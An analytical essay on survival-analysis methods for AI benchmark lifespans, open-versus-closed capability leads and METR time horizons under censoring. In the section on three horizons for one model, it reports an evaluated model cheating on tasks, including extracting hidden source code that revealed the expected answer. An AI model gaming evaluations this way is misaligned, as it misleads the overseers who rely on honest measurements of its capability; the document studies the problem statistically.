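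The comparison must include every benchmark that launched at least 12 months before the end of the record and exclude all younger ones, even those that have already ended. For example, ARC-AGI-3, one of the ten famous benchmarks, ended at six months but was only eight months old when that record closed. If no model had reached 90% by then, its status at 12 months would have been unknown, and an analyst would have left it out. Including it because it ended early would bring back the selection that the method is meant to remove.

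This method needs no assumption about the shape of the survival curve, but it uses less of the data. In Gurov's sample, predicting whether a line dies within a year would mean discarding the 41% of lines with less than a year of observation. If benchmark launches double every two years, a 12-month window excludes the newest 29% of benchmarks, and a 24-month window excludes half. A shorter window keeps more of the recent cohorts but leaves fewer events to compare.

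Small samples also limit what the comparison can detect. An analyst would need about 90 benchmarks in each cohort to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 28% to 49% at the usual 5% significance level.

If a benchmark leaves the record before the chosen age, the Kaplan–Meier estimate at that age can still include it as censored.

### Regression on launch date

A regression can use all the ages at once. In the Cox model, the hazard for a benchmark launched in year *x* is

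*h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)*

The baseline *h₀(t)* can vary with age in any way. The coefficient *β* describes the trend across launch years. If exp(*β*) is 1.2, a benchmark launched one year later has a 20% higher hazard at every age. If exp(*β*) is 1, the hazard does not depend on launch year.

The model estimates *β* by comparing each benchmark that ended with the others that lasted at least as long. Suppose three benchmarks, launched in 2020, 2022 and 2024, all reach the age of 10 months, and then the one from 2024 ends. If launch year made no difference, the chance that the 2024 benchmark would be the one to end would be 1/3. If the hazard rose by 50% per launch year, the three benchmarks would have relative hazards of 1, 2.25 and 5.06, and the chance would be 61%. The Cox estimate is the value of *β* that maximizes the product of these chances over all the endings.

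Each comparison is between benchmarks at the same age. A benchmark launched last year counts in the denominators only up to its present age, so its short record doesn't make it look short-lived.

But a single hazard ratio can hide changes in the ratio with age. Gurov found that declarations, lines that introduce something such as a variable, disappeared at about half the rate of control-flow lines in their first 90 days and at much the same rate afterwards. The single ratio for all ages was 0.83, which was wrong for both periods. The problem is worse for launch date because the newest benchmarks have been observed only while young. If recent benchmarks end early more often, but the survivors last as long as earlier ones did, the model will wrongly extend the early difference to later ages. Estimating separate ratios for the first and second years of life would reveal this.

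A Weibull model also assumes a shape for the baseline:

*S(t | x) = exp(−(t/σₓ)ᵏ)*, where *log σₓ = b₀ + b₁x*

The hazard is constant when *k* = 1 and rises with a benchmark's age when *k* is above 1. Each later launch year multiplies lifespans by exp(*b₁*). A benchmark that has ended contributes the probability density at its lifespan to the likelihood, and one that is still running contributes the probability of lasting at least as long as it has so far.

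Chen classes the Weibull model as a proportional hazards model, like Cox's, and a change in lifespans is easy to convert into a change in hazard. If the shape parameter *k* is 2 and lifespans shorten by 10% a year, the hazard is multiplied by 1/0.9² each year, a rise of about 23%. The Weibull model can also estimate a median for a cohort in which most benchmarks are still running, but that median is an extrapolation and depends on newer cohorts having the same *k* as older ones.

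### When only ended benchmarks are on the list

Sometimes an analyst has no record of launches, only a list of ended benchmarks with their dates. The invented list below comes from three cohorts of 30 benchmarks. In each cohort, 10 benchmarks last one year, 10 last two years and 10 last three years.

| Launched | Lasted 1 year | Lasted 2 years | Lasted 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years ago | 10 | 10 | 10 |
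| 2 years ago | 10 | 10 | not yet possible |
| 1 year ago | 10 | not yet possible | not yet possible |

The average lifespan seems to fall from 2 years to 1.5 and then to 1, but a method that counts backwards from the longest lifespans removes this false trend. *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* credits Lagakos and colleagues with analyzing such data in reverse time, in research on AIDS caused by blood transfusions.

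The first step is to find what share of the benchmarks that lasted at most three years lasted exactly three. Only the oldest cohort can be used for this, and the share is 10 out of 30. The second step is to find what share of those that lasted at most two years lasted exactly two. In the two older cohorts, this is 20 out of 40. The fraction of benchmarks that lasted at most two years is therefore 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the fraction that lasted at most one year is 2/3 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/3, which matches the true pattern.

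Seaman and colleagues write the estimator as

*F̂(t) = ∏ (1 − Dⱼ/Mⱼ)*, over all *j > t*

where *Dⱼ* is the number of cases with a delay of exactly *j*, and *Mⱼ* is the number with a delay of at most *j* among cases old enough for a delay of *j* to be visible. Every estimate includes the factor for the longest delay, so a few very old cases can make the whole curve unreliable. For the COVID-19 data they therefore stopped at 31 days, a limit that at least 20 people in the calculation had been ill long enough to reach.

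Reverse-time estimation can't show how many benchmarks outlast the record, so it can miss some real trends. Suppose the share of benchmarks that end within three years rose from 20% to 80%, but the distribution of endings within those three years stayed the same. The estimate would not change. The newer list of ended benchmarks would be longer, but more launches could also explain that.

A change in the mean lifespan only slightly changes the distribution of lifespans among benchmarks that end within two years. With exponential lifespans averaging 36 months, 58% of these endings come in the first year. Halving the mean to 18 months raises this to only 66%. Detecting the difference with the same reliability as before would take about 600 ended benchmarks per cohort, but only about 90 launched benchmarks per cohort if those still running were included.

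A parametric model can estimate lifespans longer than the record covers, but only by assuming a shape for their distribution. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* uses the term "naive" for an estimator that maximises the product of the densities *f(tᵢ)* and ignores truncation. The corrected version divides each density by *F(aᵢ)*, the chance that a case of that age would have ended in time to be listed.

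This correction can be very unstable. If 28 benchmarks from the 12-month-old cohort have ended, their lifespans will average six months or more about 30% of the time by chance. When that happens, the best-fitting exponential has an infinite mean. In the COVID-19 data, the corrected estimates of the share surviving more than 30 days ranged from 21% to 88%, depending on the distribution and the method, although only 2% of the sample had survived that long.

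Regression that uses only ended cases has similar limits. Brookmeyer and Liao's method, which Seaman and colleagues review, can include launch date as a predictor, but its coefficients are ratios of reverse-time hazards. A simpler weighted form of Cox regression requires the analyst to know what share of a reference group ended within the longest observation period, or to try a range of guesses. Finding the benchmarks missing from the sample will usually be easier, since most have a launch paper.

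### When one model ends many benchmarks

Benchmark lifespans can seem to shrink even when the data are complete. Suppose a new model in July 2026 passes 90% on four benchmarks, launched in July 2022, July 2024, July 2025 and January 2026. Their lifespans are 48, 24, 12 and 6 months, exactly one month shorter for each month later the benchmark launched. An ordinary regression treats these as four independent pieces of evidence, although they all come from a single model release.

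Lines of code also disappear together. Of the lines that the projects Gurov studied added in one half-year and deleted within a year, 44% were removed in the 100 largest deletions. When Gurov calculated standard errors that allowed lines in the same project to be related, the confidence intervals became 2.4 to 19 times as wide, and nine effects that had looked significant no longer did. Among 22 published studies of code lifetimes that Gurov checked, ten compared groups with tests that treat code elements as independent, and none made this kind of correction.

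Benchmarks that are still running have not been ended by any model, so analysts can't group every case by the model that ended it. They can instead split each lifespan into calendar quarters, with one row of data for each quarter in which the benchmark was observed. A regression can then estimate the chance that a benchmark ends in a given quarter, using standard errors that allow rows from the same quarter to be correlated. This method needs many quarters to work well, and the record of modern language models is still short.

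The three time scales cause another difficulty, because the calendar date is always the launch date plus the benchmark's age. Suppose the logarithm of the hazard changes steadily with all three:

*log h = α × age + β × launch + γ × calendar date = (α + γ) × age + (β + γ) × launch*

Data can show only the two sums. If the hazard rises by 20% per launch year, newer benchmarks may be less durable (*β*), or better models may make every benchmark easier to beat over time (*γ*). Event dates can separate age from launch date, which a single snapshot can't do, but they can't separate *β* from *γ*.

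Both explanations give the same forecasts as long as the trends continue. If model progress stopped, new benchmarks would last longer under the calendar explanation but not under the launch explanation. The cause of a sudden change is easier to identify than the cause of a steady one. If benchmarks of every age started ending more often in the same quarter, a new generation of models would be a more likely cause than a change in how people build tests.

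### Newer benchmarks are often harder

Benchmark makers respond to earlier failures. According to Contextual AI, researchers built much harder tests because models had quickly saturated GLUE and SuperGLUE. Progress on the harder tests was slightly slower, which Contextual AI attributes to their difficulty and to evaluating models with few or no examples.

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports low early scores on some later benchmarks. The best system scored 8.80% on Humanity's Last Exam, and AI systems solved only 2% of FrontierMath problems. Benchmarks with low early scores can still be short-lived. FrontierMath's hardest tier lasted just 14 months under the 90% rule.

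The lifespan of a benchmark depends on how far beyond current models its makers set it and how fast the models improve:

*lifespan ≈ distance to the threshold at launch / speed of progress*

Ho and colleagues' statistical model can be used to measure both how far a new benchmark starts above the best model and how fast models improve. It places benchmark difficulty and model capability on one scale, without assuming how capability changes over time. Suppose the best model gains 10 points a year on this scale. A benchmark that starts 30 points above the best model will last three years. If progress doubles to 20 points a year and new benchmarks start 60 points above the best model, the lifespan is still three years. If progress stays at 10 points a year but new benchmarks start only 15 points above, the lifespan falls to 18 months.

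Benchmark lifespans can therefore stay constant while AI progress accelerates, or shrink without any acceleration. To separate these possibilities, an analyst can add the starting distance to the regression and check whether benchmarks of equal difficulty now end sooner. The unadjusted trend may be more useful to someone planning a new benchmark, because it includes benchmark makers' attempts to keep up with AI progress.

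### Moving the end of the record

An analyst can check whether truncation is producing a decline by deleting everything that happened after some earlier date and repeating the analysis, to see whether the shortest lifespans move to the benchmarks that were newest then. The table shows this check for invented cohorts launched each January, with a constant true mean lifespan of 36 months. Each figure averages only the lifespans that had ended by the cutoff.

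| Launched in | Record ends January 2022 | Record ends January 2024 | Record ends January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 24.7 months | 28.8 months | 31.6 months |
| 2021 | 5.7 months | 15.0 months | 22.0 months |
| 2023 | – | 5.7 months | 15.0 months |
| 2025 | – | – | 5.7 months |

At every cutoff, benchmarks launched in the previous year have an average measured lifespan of 5.7 months. In January 2022, lifespans would therefore have seemed to collapse for the 2021 benchmarks, but four years later the average for that group is 22 months. Because these averages keep rising as data come in, they don't estimate the full lifespan.

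This check can't show that true lifespans are constant, because if they really are shrinking, the newest cohort will also have the shortest lifespans at every cutoff. A drop that always appears in the newest cohort is therefore only a warning about the method. The share of benchmarks that ended within 12 months is more informative. If the mean lifespan is constant at 36 months, this share stays at 28% from cohort to cohort. A cohort's share also doesn't change when later data arrive.

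The analyst must also recreate the earlier record accurately. A list of benchmarks that people remember in 2026 omits some that were prominent in 2022, and these will still be missing if the analyst only deletes later scores from the list.

### The case for real acceleration

Benchmarks may still be ending sooner than they used to. GLUE had a short life, regardless of what the chart leaves out. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* also reports that a sizeable portion of new benchmarks in fields such as language processing quickly headed towards saturation. The share of new benchmarks that do this is better evidence than a list of benchmarks that have ended, but establishing a trend would require the same share for older benchmarks at the same age.

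Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines four measures of AI capability and finds a clear acceleration in several, which seems to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may not extend to tasks with answers that are harder to check. Faster progress would shorten benchmark lifespans unless makers set new tests further beyond what current models can do, so there is some reason to expect a real decline.

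Comparing benchmarks at the same age could directly support the claim that lifespans are getting shorter. If 28% of the benchmarks launched in 2021 and 49% of those launched in 2025 had ended within 12 months, truncation could not explain the difference, provided both groups included every launch that met the same criteria. The newer benchmarks would have ended sooner, though the cause could be faster progress, easier tests or one exceptional model.

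The ten famous benchmarks are too few for a reliable test of whether lifespans are shrinking, and the result depends on the age at which they are compared. By 16 months, none of the five launched by 2021 had passed 90%, while two of the three later ones whose status at that age is known had. By 12 months, none in either group had.

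## How long a capability lead lasts before it is matched

Survival analysis can also measure how long one group of models stays ahead of another. The best-documented case is the lead of closed models, which people can use only through a developer's service, over open-weight models, which anyone can download. The lead begins when a closed model first reaches a given level of capability and ends when an open-weight model reaches the same level.

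Anyone who relies on a developer to restrict a dangerous capability needs to know how long capability leads last. A developer can cut off access to a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### Score thresholds and pending leads

The simplest way to measure a level of capability is with a benchmark score. An analyst sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points. A lead begins when a closed model first crosses a threshold and ends when an open-weight model crosses the same one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first closed model to cross several thresholds that the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 crossed on 20 January 2025, so each of those leads lasted 4.3 months. If no open-weight model has crossed a threshold by the end of the record, the lead is pending and therefore right-censored.

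A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks used this method and found about 110 gaps that had closed. The best open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and has grown since.

The difference between private and public benchmarks suggests that developers of open-weight models train more heavily on benchmark-like tasks or let public test questions get into their training data. But part of the difference may come from two testing problems that would make the gap on private benchmarks look too long. To protect private questions, some evaluators run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data, and a faulty setup at the host can lower a model's score. Closed models may also have had an unfair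 advantage on some private benchmarks, since OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems.

The method also assumes that every important model was tested on every benchmark, which was true of few benchmarks. If the first open-weight model able to cross a threshold was never tested, the lead looks too long, and if the missing model was closed, the lead looks too short. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge each threshold and reject those where a missing model would probably have changed the gap significantly. They overruled some of its rejections and none of its acceptances, so the 110 gaps depend partly on judgement. They also counted each pair of models only once per benchmark, however many thresholds the pair shared. Some of the scores from 2023 and 2024 were reported by the models' own developers.

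The first model to cross a threshold is also more likely than others to have had a lucky run. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to cross early by luck. The comparison includes a caveat about this bias but no estimate of its size.

### Two ways to date a gap

The lead that o1-preview held until R1 matched it can be dated to September 2024, when the closed model came out, or to January 2025, when the open one did. The choice doesn't affect the length of any lead, but it can change the trend in lead lengths over time.

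The 17-benchmark comparison dates each gap by the open model's release because it excludes leads that have not yet been matched. If it used the closed model's release date, the most recent closed models would appear only where an open model had matched them quickly. The same truncation makes recent benchmarks look short-lived.

An invented example shows how well the choice works. Suppose closed models cross four new thresholds every three months, and open models match one of each four after 3 months, one after 6, one after 9 and one after 12. The true average gap is always 7.5 months. The table gives the average of the finished gaps under each rule.

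| Months before the end of the record | Dated by closed release | Dated by open release |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 9 | 6.0 months | 7.5 months |
| 6 | 4.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 3 | 3.0 months | 7.5 months |

The lead seems to shrink by more than half in nine months when it is dated by the closed model's release, although nothing has changed. Dating it by the open model's release gives the correct lead throughout, so the argument for that method holds in this case.

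This result holds because new leads open at a steady rate. If the number of new leads doubled every year, the average in the right-hand column would be 6.9 months, and if it doubled every six months, 6.2 months, just as a growing number of launches lowers the average lifespan of ended benchmarks. The trend would still be flat as long as the growth rate stayed the same, so comparisons between years would be fair even though every figure was too low. But if benchmark makers suddenly added many new tests, the gap could appear to narrow.

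Both rules leave out leads that never end. If a quarter of the thresholds in the example were never matched by open models, the figure in the right-hand column would still be 7.5 months.

A bigger problem arises if open models stop improving. No open model then crosses a new threshold, so no gap closes and the series gets no new points. The last estimate stays at 7.5 months while the actual lag grows by a month every month, and a reader of the chart could easily conclude that the lag is stable.

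Dating leads by the open model's release therefore measures how long recently matched leads lasted. This is useful for describing the present, but someone deciding how to release a closed model today wants to know how long its lead will last. Estimating that requires dating leads by the closed model's release and including those not yet matched.

### Putting the pending leads back

In this invented race, the record ends at month 18.

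| Threshold | Closed model crosses it | Open model crosses it | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | month 0 | month 5 | 5 months |
| 2 | month 3 | month 9 | 6 months |
| 3 | month 6 | month 13 | 7 months |
| 4 | month 9 | not yet | more than 9 months |
| 5 | month 12 | not yet | more than 6 months |
| 6 | month 15 | not yet | more than 3 months |

The median of the three finished leads is 6 months. With the pending leads included, the Kaplan–Meier estimator gives survival probabilities of 0.8 after 5 months, 0.6 after 6 and 0.3 after 7, so the median is 7 months. If each lead were dated by the open release that matched it, the series would show leads of 5, 6 and 7 months and then nothing for the last five months of the record, even though the fourth lead became longer than any finished lead during those months.

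The same calculation is possible with real models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number, which is 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. Epoch AI lists these scores with release dates, so an analyst can find when an open-weight model first scored at least as high as each closed record-holder. The next table does this for every closed model that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, using data up to 30 June 2026. The lead lengths and the estimates based on them are new calculations, not figures published by Epoch AI.

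| Closed model | Released | First open-weight match | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 7.2 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 3.8 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 9.4 months |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 7.6 months |
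| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 8.4 months |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 6.4 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | none yet | more than 7.4 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | none yet | more than 6.6 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | none yet | more than 4.8 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | none yet | more than 3.8 months |
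| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | none yet | more than 2.2 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | none yet | more than 0.7 months |

The median length of the seven finished leads is 7.2 months. Including the pending leads with the Kaplan–Meier method raises the median only slightly, to 7.6 months, because the finished leads are fairly similar in length and most of the pending ones began recently.

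The pending leads matter more for the trend, because leaving them out can make it look as if open models are catching up faster. Among finished leads, ordered by the closed model's release date, the length seems to fall from 9.4 months for o3 to 6.4 for GPT-5 Pro. But the next lead in the table, Gemini 3 Pro's, had already lasted 7.4 months and was still running.

Moonshot released Kimi K3, another open-weight model, sixteen days after this record ended, and it scored 157.3. If its weights came out on the same day, it ended the leads of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex after 7.9, 7.1 and 5.3 months. Extending the record to 31 July lowers the Kaplan–Meier median to 7.2 months.

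Small differences in score can change the length of a lead by months. Qwen3-235B Thinking matched Gemini 2.5 Pro by a margin of 0.14 points. If it had fallen just short, the next open-weight model to match Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in September 2025, and the lead would have lasted 6.0 months instead of 3.8. The table excludes GLM-5.1 because Epoch AI's earlier tables don't show whether its weights are open. Including it would end the two GPT-5 leads 13 days sooner.

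### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of how far open-weight models are behind. They use different methods and cover different abilities.

| Published | What it covers | Lag | How the lag is measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | about 3 months | Average distance in time between the open and closed record lines |
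| 29 May 2026 | ECI, 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months | Average of a separate lag for each day |
| 23 September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months | Open against closed models on one benchmark |
| 16 October 2026 | ECI for cybersecurity | 6–7 months | The best open model against the past closed frontier |

For its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI plotted one line for the best closed-model score over time and another for the best open-model score. At each score both lines had reached, it measured how much later the open line got there. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. An open model counted as caught up if its score wasn't significantly lower than the closed model's. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, so it counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months.

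This method needs both lines to reach a score, so it leaves out every score that open models hadn't reached. The best open-weight model with a score at the time was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, at about 140, while GPT-5 had reached 150. OpenAI's o3, at 144, had been ahead of open models for more than six months, but the average didn't include its lead because no open model had matched it yet.

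Missing scores had the opposite effect. Epoch AI gives a model an index score only if it has at least four benchmark results, so recent open models can be missing. In October 2025 it warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, and suggested that gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2 had likely improved on R1. The later table supports the warning, since Qwen3-235B Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, both released before the end of October, score about 145, above R1's revised 142.0. However, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.7, below R1.

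The May 2026 estimate handles pending leads better. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. If open models stall, the lag grows every day, so the estimate reflects the stall immediately.

In the invented race above, the daily lag is 7 months just before the open model's release at month 13. It drops to 4 months on release, because the new model matches the level closed models were at until month 9, and then climbs to 9 months by month 18. The lag averages 4.5 months over the whole 18 months, although the finished leads lasted 6 months on average. The daily average is lower here because each finished lead is measured just before a new open model arrives, when the lag is longest. An average lag of four months is therefore consistent with leads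 that typically last six months or more.

This also explains why one data point in the 17-benchmark comparison puts Kimi K2.5 about 10 months behind on ARC-AGI-2, although the model was closer to the frontier than that. The figure measures how long one of the leads it ended had lasted.

The definition of catching up also has a large effect on the estimate. To allow for noise in the scores, Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open model counted as having plausibly caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of these samples. Requiring the open model's actual score to be higher than the closed model's would have raised the estimate from four months to six.

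The 5% rule makes it easier for a model to count as having caught up when scores are uncertain, but failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that two models are equal. In the later table, the closed model Qwen3-Max scores 143.8, with a 90% interval that reaches 157.8. An open model with an interval that wide might count as having caught up with models 14 points ahead of it, which is about a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

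The average score gap supports the stricter rule. Epoch AI found that open models were 8 points behind in the first five months of 2026, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an 8-point gap is equivalent to about seven months of progress. Epoch AI also says that four months may be too low because open models do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

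Epoch AI describes the four-month lag as slightly larger than its earlier estimate of three months, but the difference doesn't show that open models have fallen further behind. The two estimates use different methods, and the earlier one is an average over almost three years, with a 90% interval that includes four months. The listed lags also don't show the gap narrowing, although the introduction to *Open-weight models* claims that open models are getting closer to the best proprietary ones.

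In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar comparison for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow cyber tasks, and matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on simulated networks that require longer attacks. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months. The lower figure comes from the narrow tasks and the higher one from the simulated networks, so the range isn't a margin of error.

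AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models, and it concludes that the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's later estimate of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity is compatible with this, because it concerns a different model and different tests. The estimate for general capabilities is four months under the lenient rule and six under the strict one. Since the strict estimate is about the same as the cybersecurity figure, the results don't show that open models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general.

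### Time at the top of the index

Closed models also overtake each other. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-4 had led its index for much longer than any model since. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led the index, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. The longest of these leads were 98 days for o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

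The leader at the time of the analysis was GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026. Epoch AI measured its lead only up to the latest available data and said that it could grow. Calculating the median this way treats an unfinished lead as if it had ended, which could make the estimate too low.

GPT-5.5 Pro's unfinished lead couldn't have lowered the median. Epoch AI's data included a model released on 16 June, so GPT-5.5 Pro had been ahead for at least 54 days. That is more than seven weeks and already above the median, and the lead would stay above it however much longer it lasted. If the unfinished lead had been only three weeks long, nobody could have known which side of the median it would end up on.

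In the July data, GPT-5.5 Pro still led with a score of 161.29, ahead of Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, at 161.00. Epoch AI recalculates the index as it adds benchmarks and models, and its later table gives GPT-5.5 Pro 161.71 and Claude Fable 5 162.48. By these scores, Claude Fable 5 took first place on the day it came out, and GPT-5.5 Pro's lead lasted 47 days. Later data normally lengthen a right-censored lifespan or leave it unchanged, but here they shortened it, because the recalculation moved the end of the lead to 9 June, before the earlier record had closed.

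In the later table, the 16 finished leads after GPT-4's have a median of 48 days. Including Claude Fable 5, which still led on 31 July after 52 days, raises the median only slightly, to a Kaplan–Meier estimate of 49 days.

A bigger concern is that a model can take the lead by any margin, however small. GPT-4's lead ended when Claude 3 Opus scored 0.3 points higher, although both scores have 90% intervals several points wide. Epoch AI says that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several leads.

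If a new leader must beat the old one by at least 3 points, roughly the distance from a recent model's score to the edge of its 90% interval, GPT-4's lead in the later table extends to 464 days, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only eight models lead after that, and the Kaplan–Meier median of their leads is 84 days, or 12 weeks. This median is sensitive to the exact margin required. GPT-5 beat o3 by 2.94 points, so it never becomes the leader under the 3-point rule. With a margin of 2.9 points it does, and the median rises to about 14 weeks.

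The time a model spends in first place is a poor guide to how long closed models remain the only ones with a given capability, whichever margin an analyst chooses. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first for only 23 days before GPT-5.2 Pro overtook it, but no open-weight model matched its score for almost eight months.

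## Fitting a capability trend when the newest models exceed the test

Tracking capability over time requires a usable score for the newest models, which a saturated test can't provide. If two models solve every task, their measured abilities are right-censored, meaning we know only that both are at least as capable as the hardest tasks require.

When a model exceeds the test, its release date is known but its position on the capability scale is censored. A benchmark's lifespan is censored because the record ended too soon, so waiting will eventually reveal it. Waiting won't reveal the model's ability, because the model will get the same perfect score next year, so measuring it requires a harder test. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale, where, as Epoch AI points out, a very weak model and an even weaker one both score 0%.

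### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their capability with the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model should complete successfully half the time. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

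METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

*P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))*

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's probability of success is one half. The fit uses the *h* and *β* that make the observed results most probable.

This formula allows *h* to exceed the length of the longest task. If a model solved every task, the fit would keep improving as *h* grew, so there would be no finite estimate. If it failed only a few long tasks, the estimate would depend heavily on those few.

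METR ran into this problem in May 2026, when it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are at least 16 hours long, and METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The intervals had started to widen upwards before then. In Epoch AI's copy of METR's earlier estimates, GPT-4 has a horizon of 5.4 minutes, with an upper limit 1.8 times as long. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4.8 hours, with an upper limit of 20.4 hours, more than four times the estimate.

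Near the top of the range, the horizon also depends on results from short tasks. In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this change only added successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve had to slope gently to fit occasional failures on easy tasks, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so there were few results at the far end to constrain the curve.

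The same note reports estimates under several other reasonable choices. Excluding publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did well on a handful of public research tasks. The tasks with the longest recorded human times probably include some on which people happened to be slow, so their true lengths are probably shorter. Correcting for this might lower the horizon by 25–40%, although METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain. Most of the alternatives lower the estimate but stay within its wide confidence interval, and METR regards task selection as a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

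### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon depends on how the analyst scores such attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
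| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

If horizons double every four months, the distance from 11.3 to 270 hours is about a year and a half of progress.

Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. It also biases the estimated horizon unless cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have solved the task honestly. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those attempts removes failures and makes the estimate too long. Counting them all as failures makes the estimate too short if the model could have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

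METR doesn't treat any of the three figures as robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, based partly on scores OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in capabilities. That is reasonable in a risk assessment. But an analyst who used this judgement to choose a horizon for Sol, and then added that horizon to the trend, would be reasoning in a circle, because the judgement already relies partly on the trend.

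### What a ceiling does to the trend

Suppose four models come out six months apart, and the longest task on the test takes 16 hours. The analyst records the last model at the 16-hour limit.

| Month of release | True horizon | Recorded horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 6 | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 12 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 18 | 64 hours | 16 hours |

The true horizon quadruples every six months, so it doubles every three. The analyst fits a straight line to the base-2 logarithms of the recorded horizons, which are 0, 2, 4 and 4. The line rises by 0.233 a month, so the estimated doubling time is about 4.3 months. At month 18 the line reaches 4.6, which corresponds to a horizon of about 24 hours, while the true horizon is 64 hours.

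One capped value out of four therefore makes progress look much slower. More capped models would worsen the effect, because each would add another point at 16 hours, and the chart would show capability levelling off.

### Using the lower bound

Tobit regression, named after the economist James Tobin, treats the last value as "at least 16 hours". It looks for the line *a + bx*, where *x* is the release date, that maximises

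*L = ∏ (1/σ) φ((yᵢ − a − bxᵢ)/σ) × ∏ [1 − Φ((c − a − bxⱼ)/σ)]*

The first product covers the models with a measured horizon *yᵢ*, in doublings, and compares each horizon with the trend line. The second covers the models beyond the limit *c*, each of which contributes the probability of a result above *c*. Here *σ* is the spread of results around the line, and *φ* and *Φ* are the normal density and cumulative probability. A benchmark that is still running contributes to a survival model in the same way, through the probability of lasting at least as long as it has so far.

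In the example, if *σ* is half a doubling, the line with a 3-month doubling time is about six times as likely as the line with a 4.3-month doubling time. The 3-month line passes exactly through the first three points and predicts 64 hours for the fourth, which makes a result above 16 hours almost certain. The 4.3-month line misses the first three points by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8 doublings and gives the fourth an 88% chance of exceeding 16 hours.

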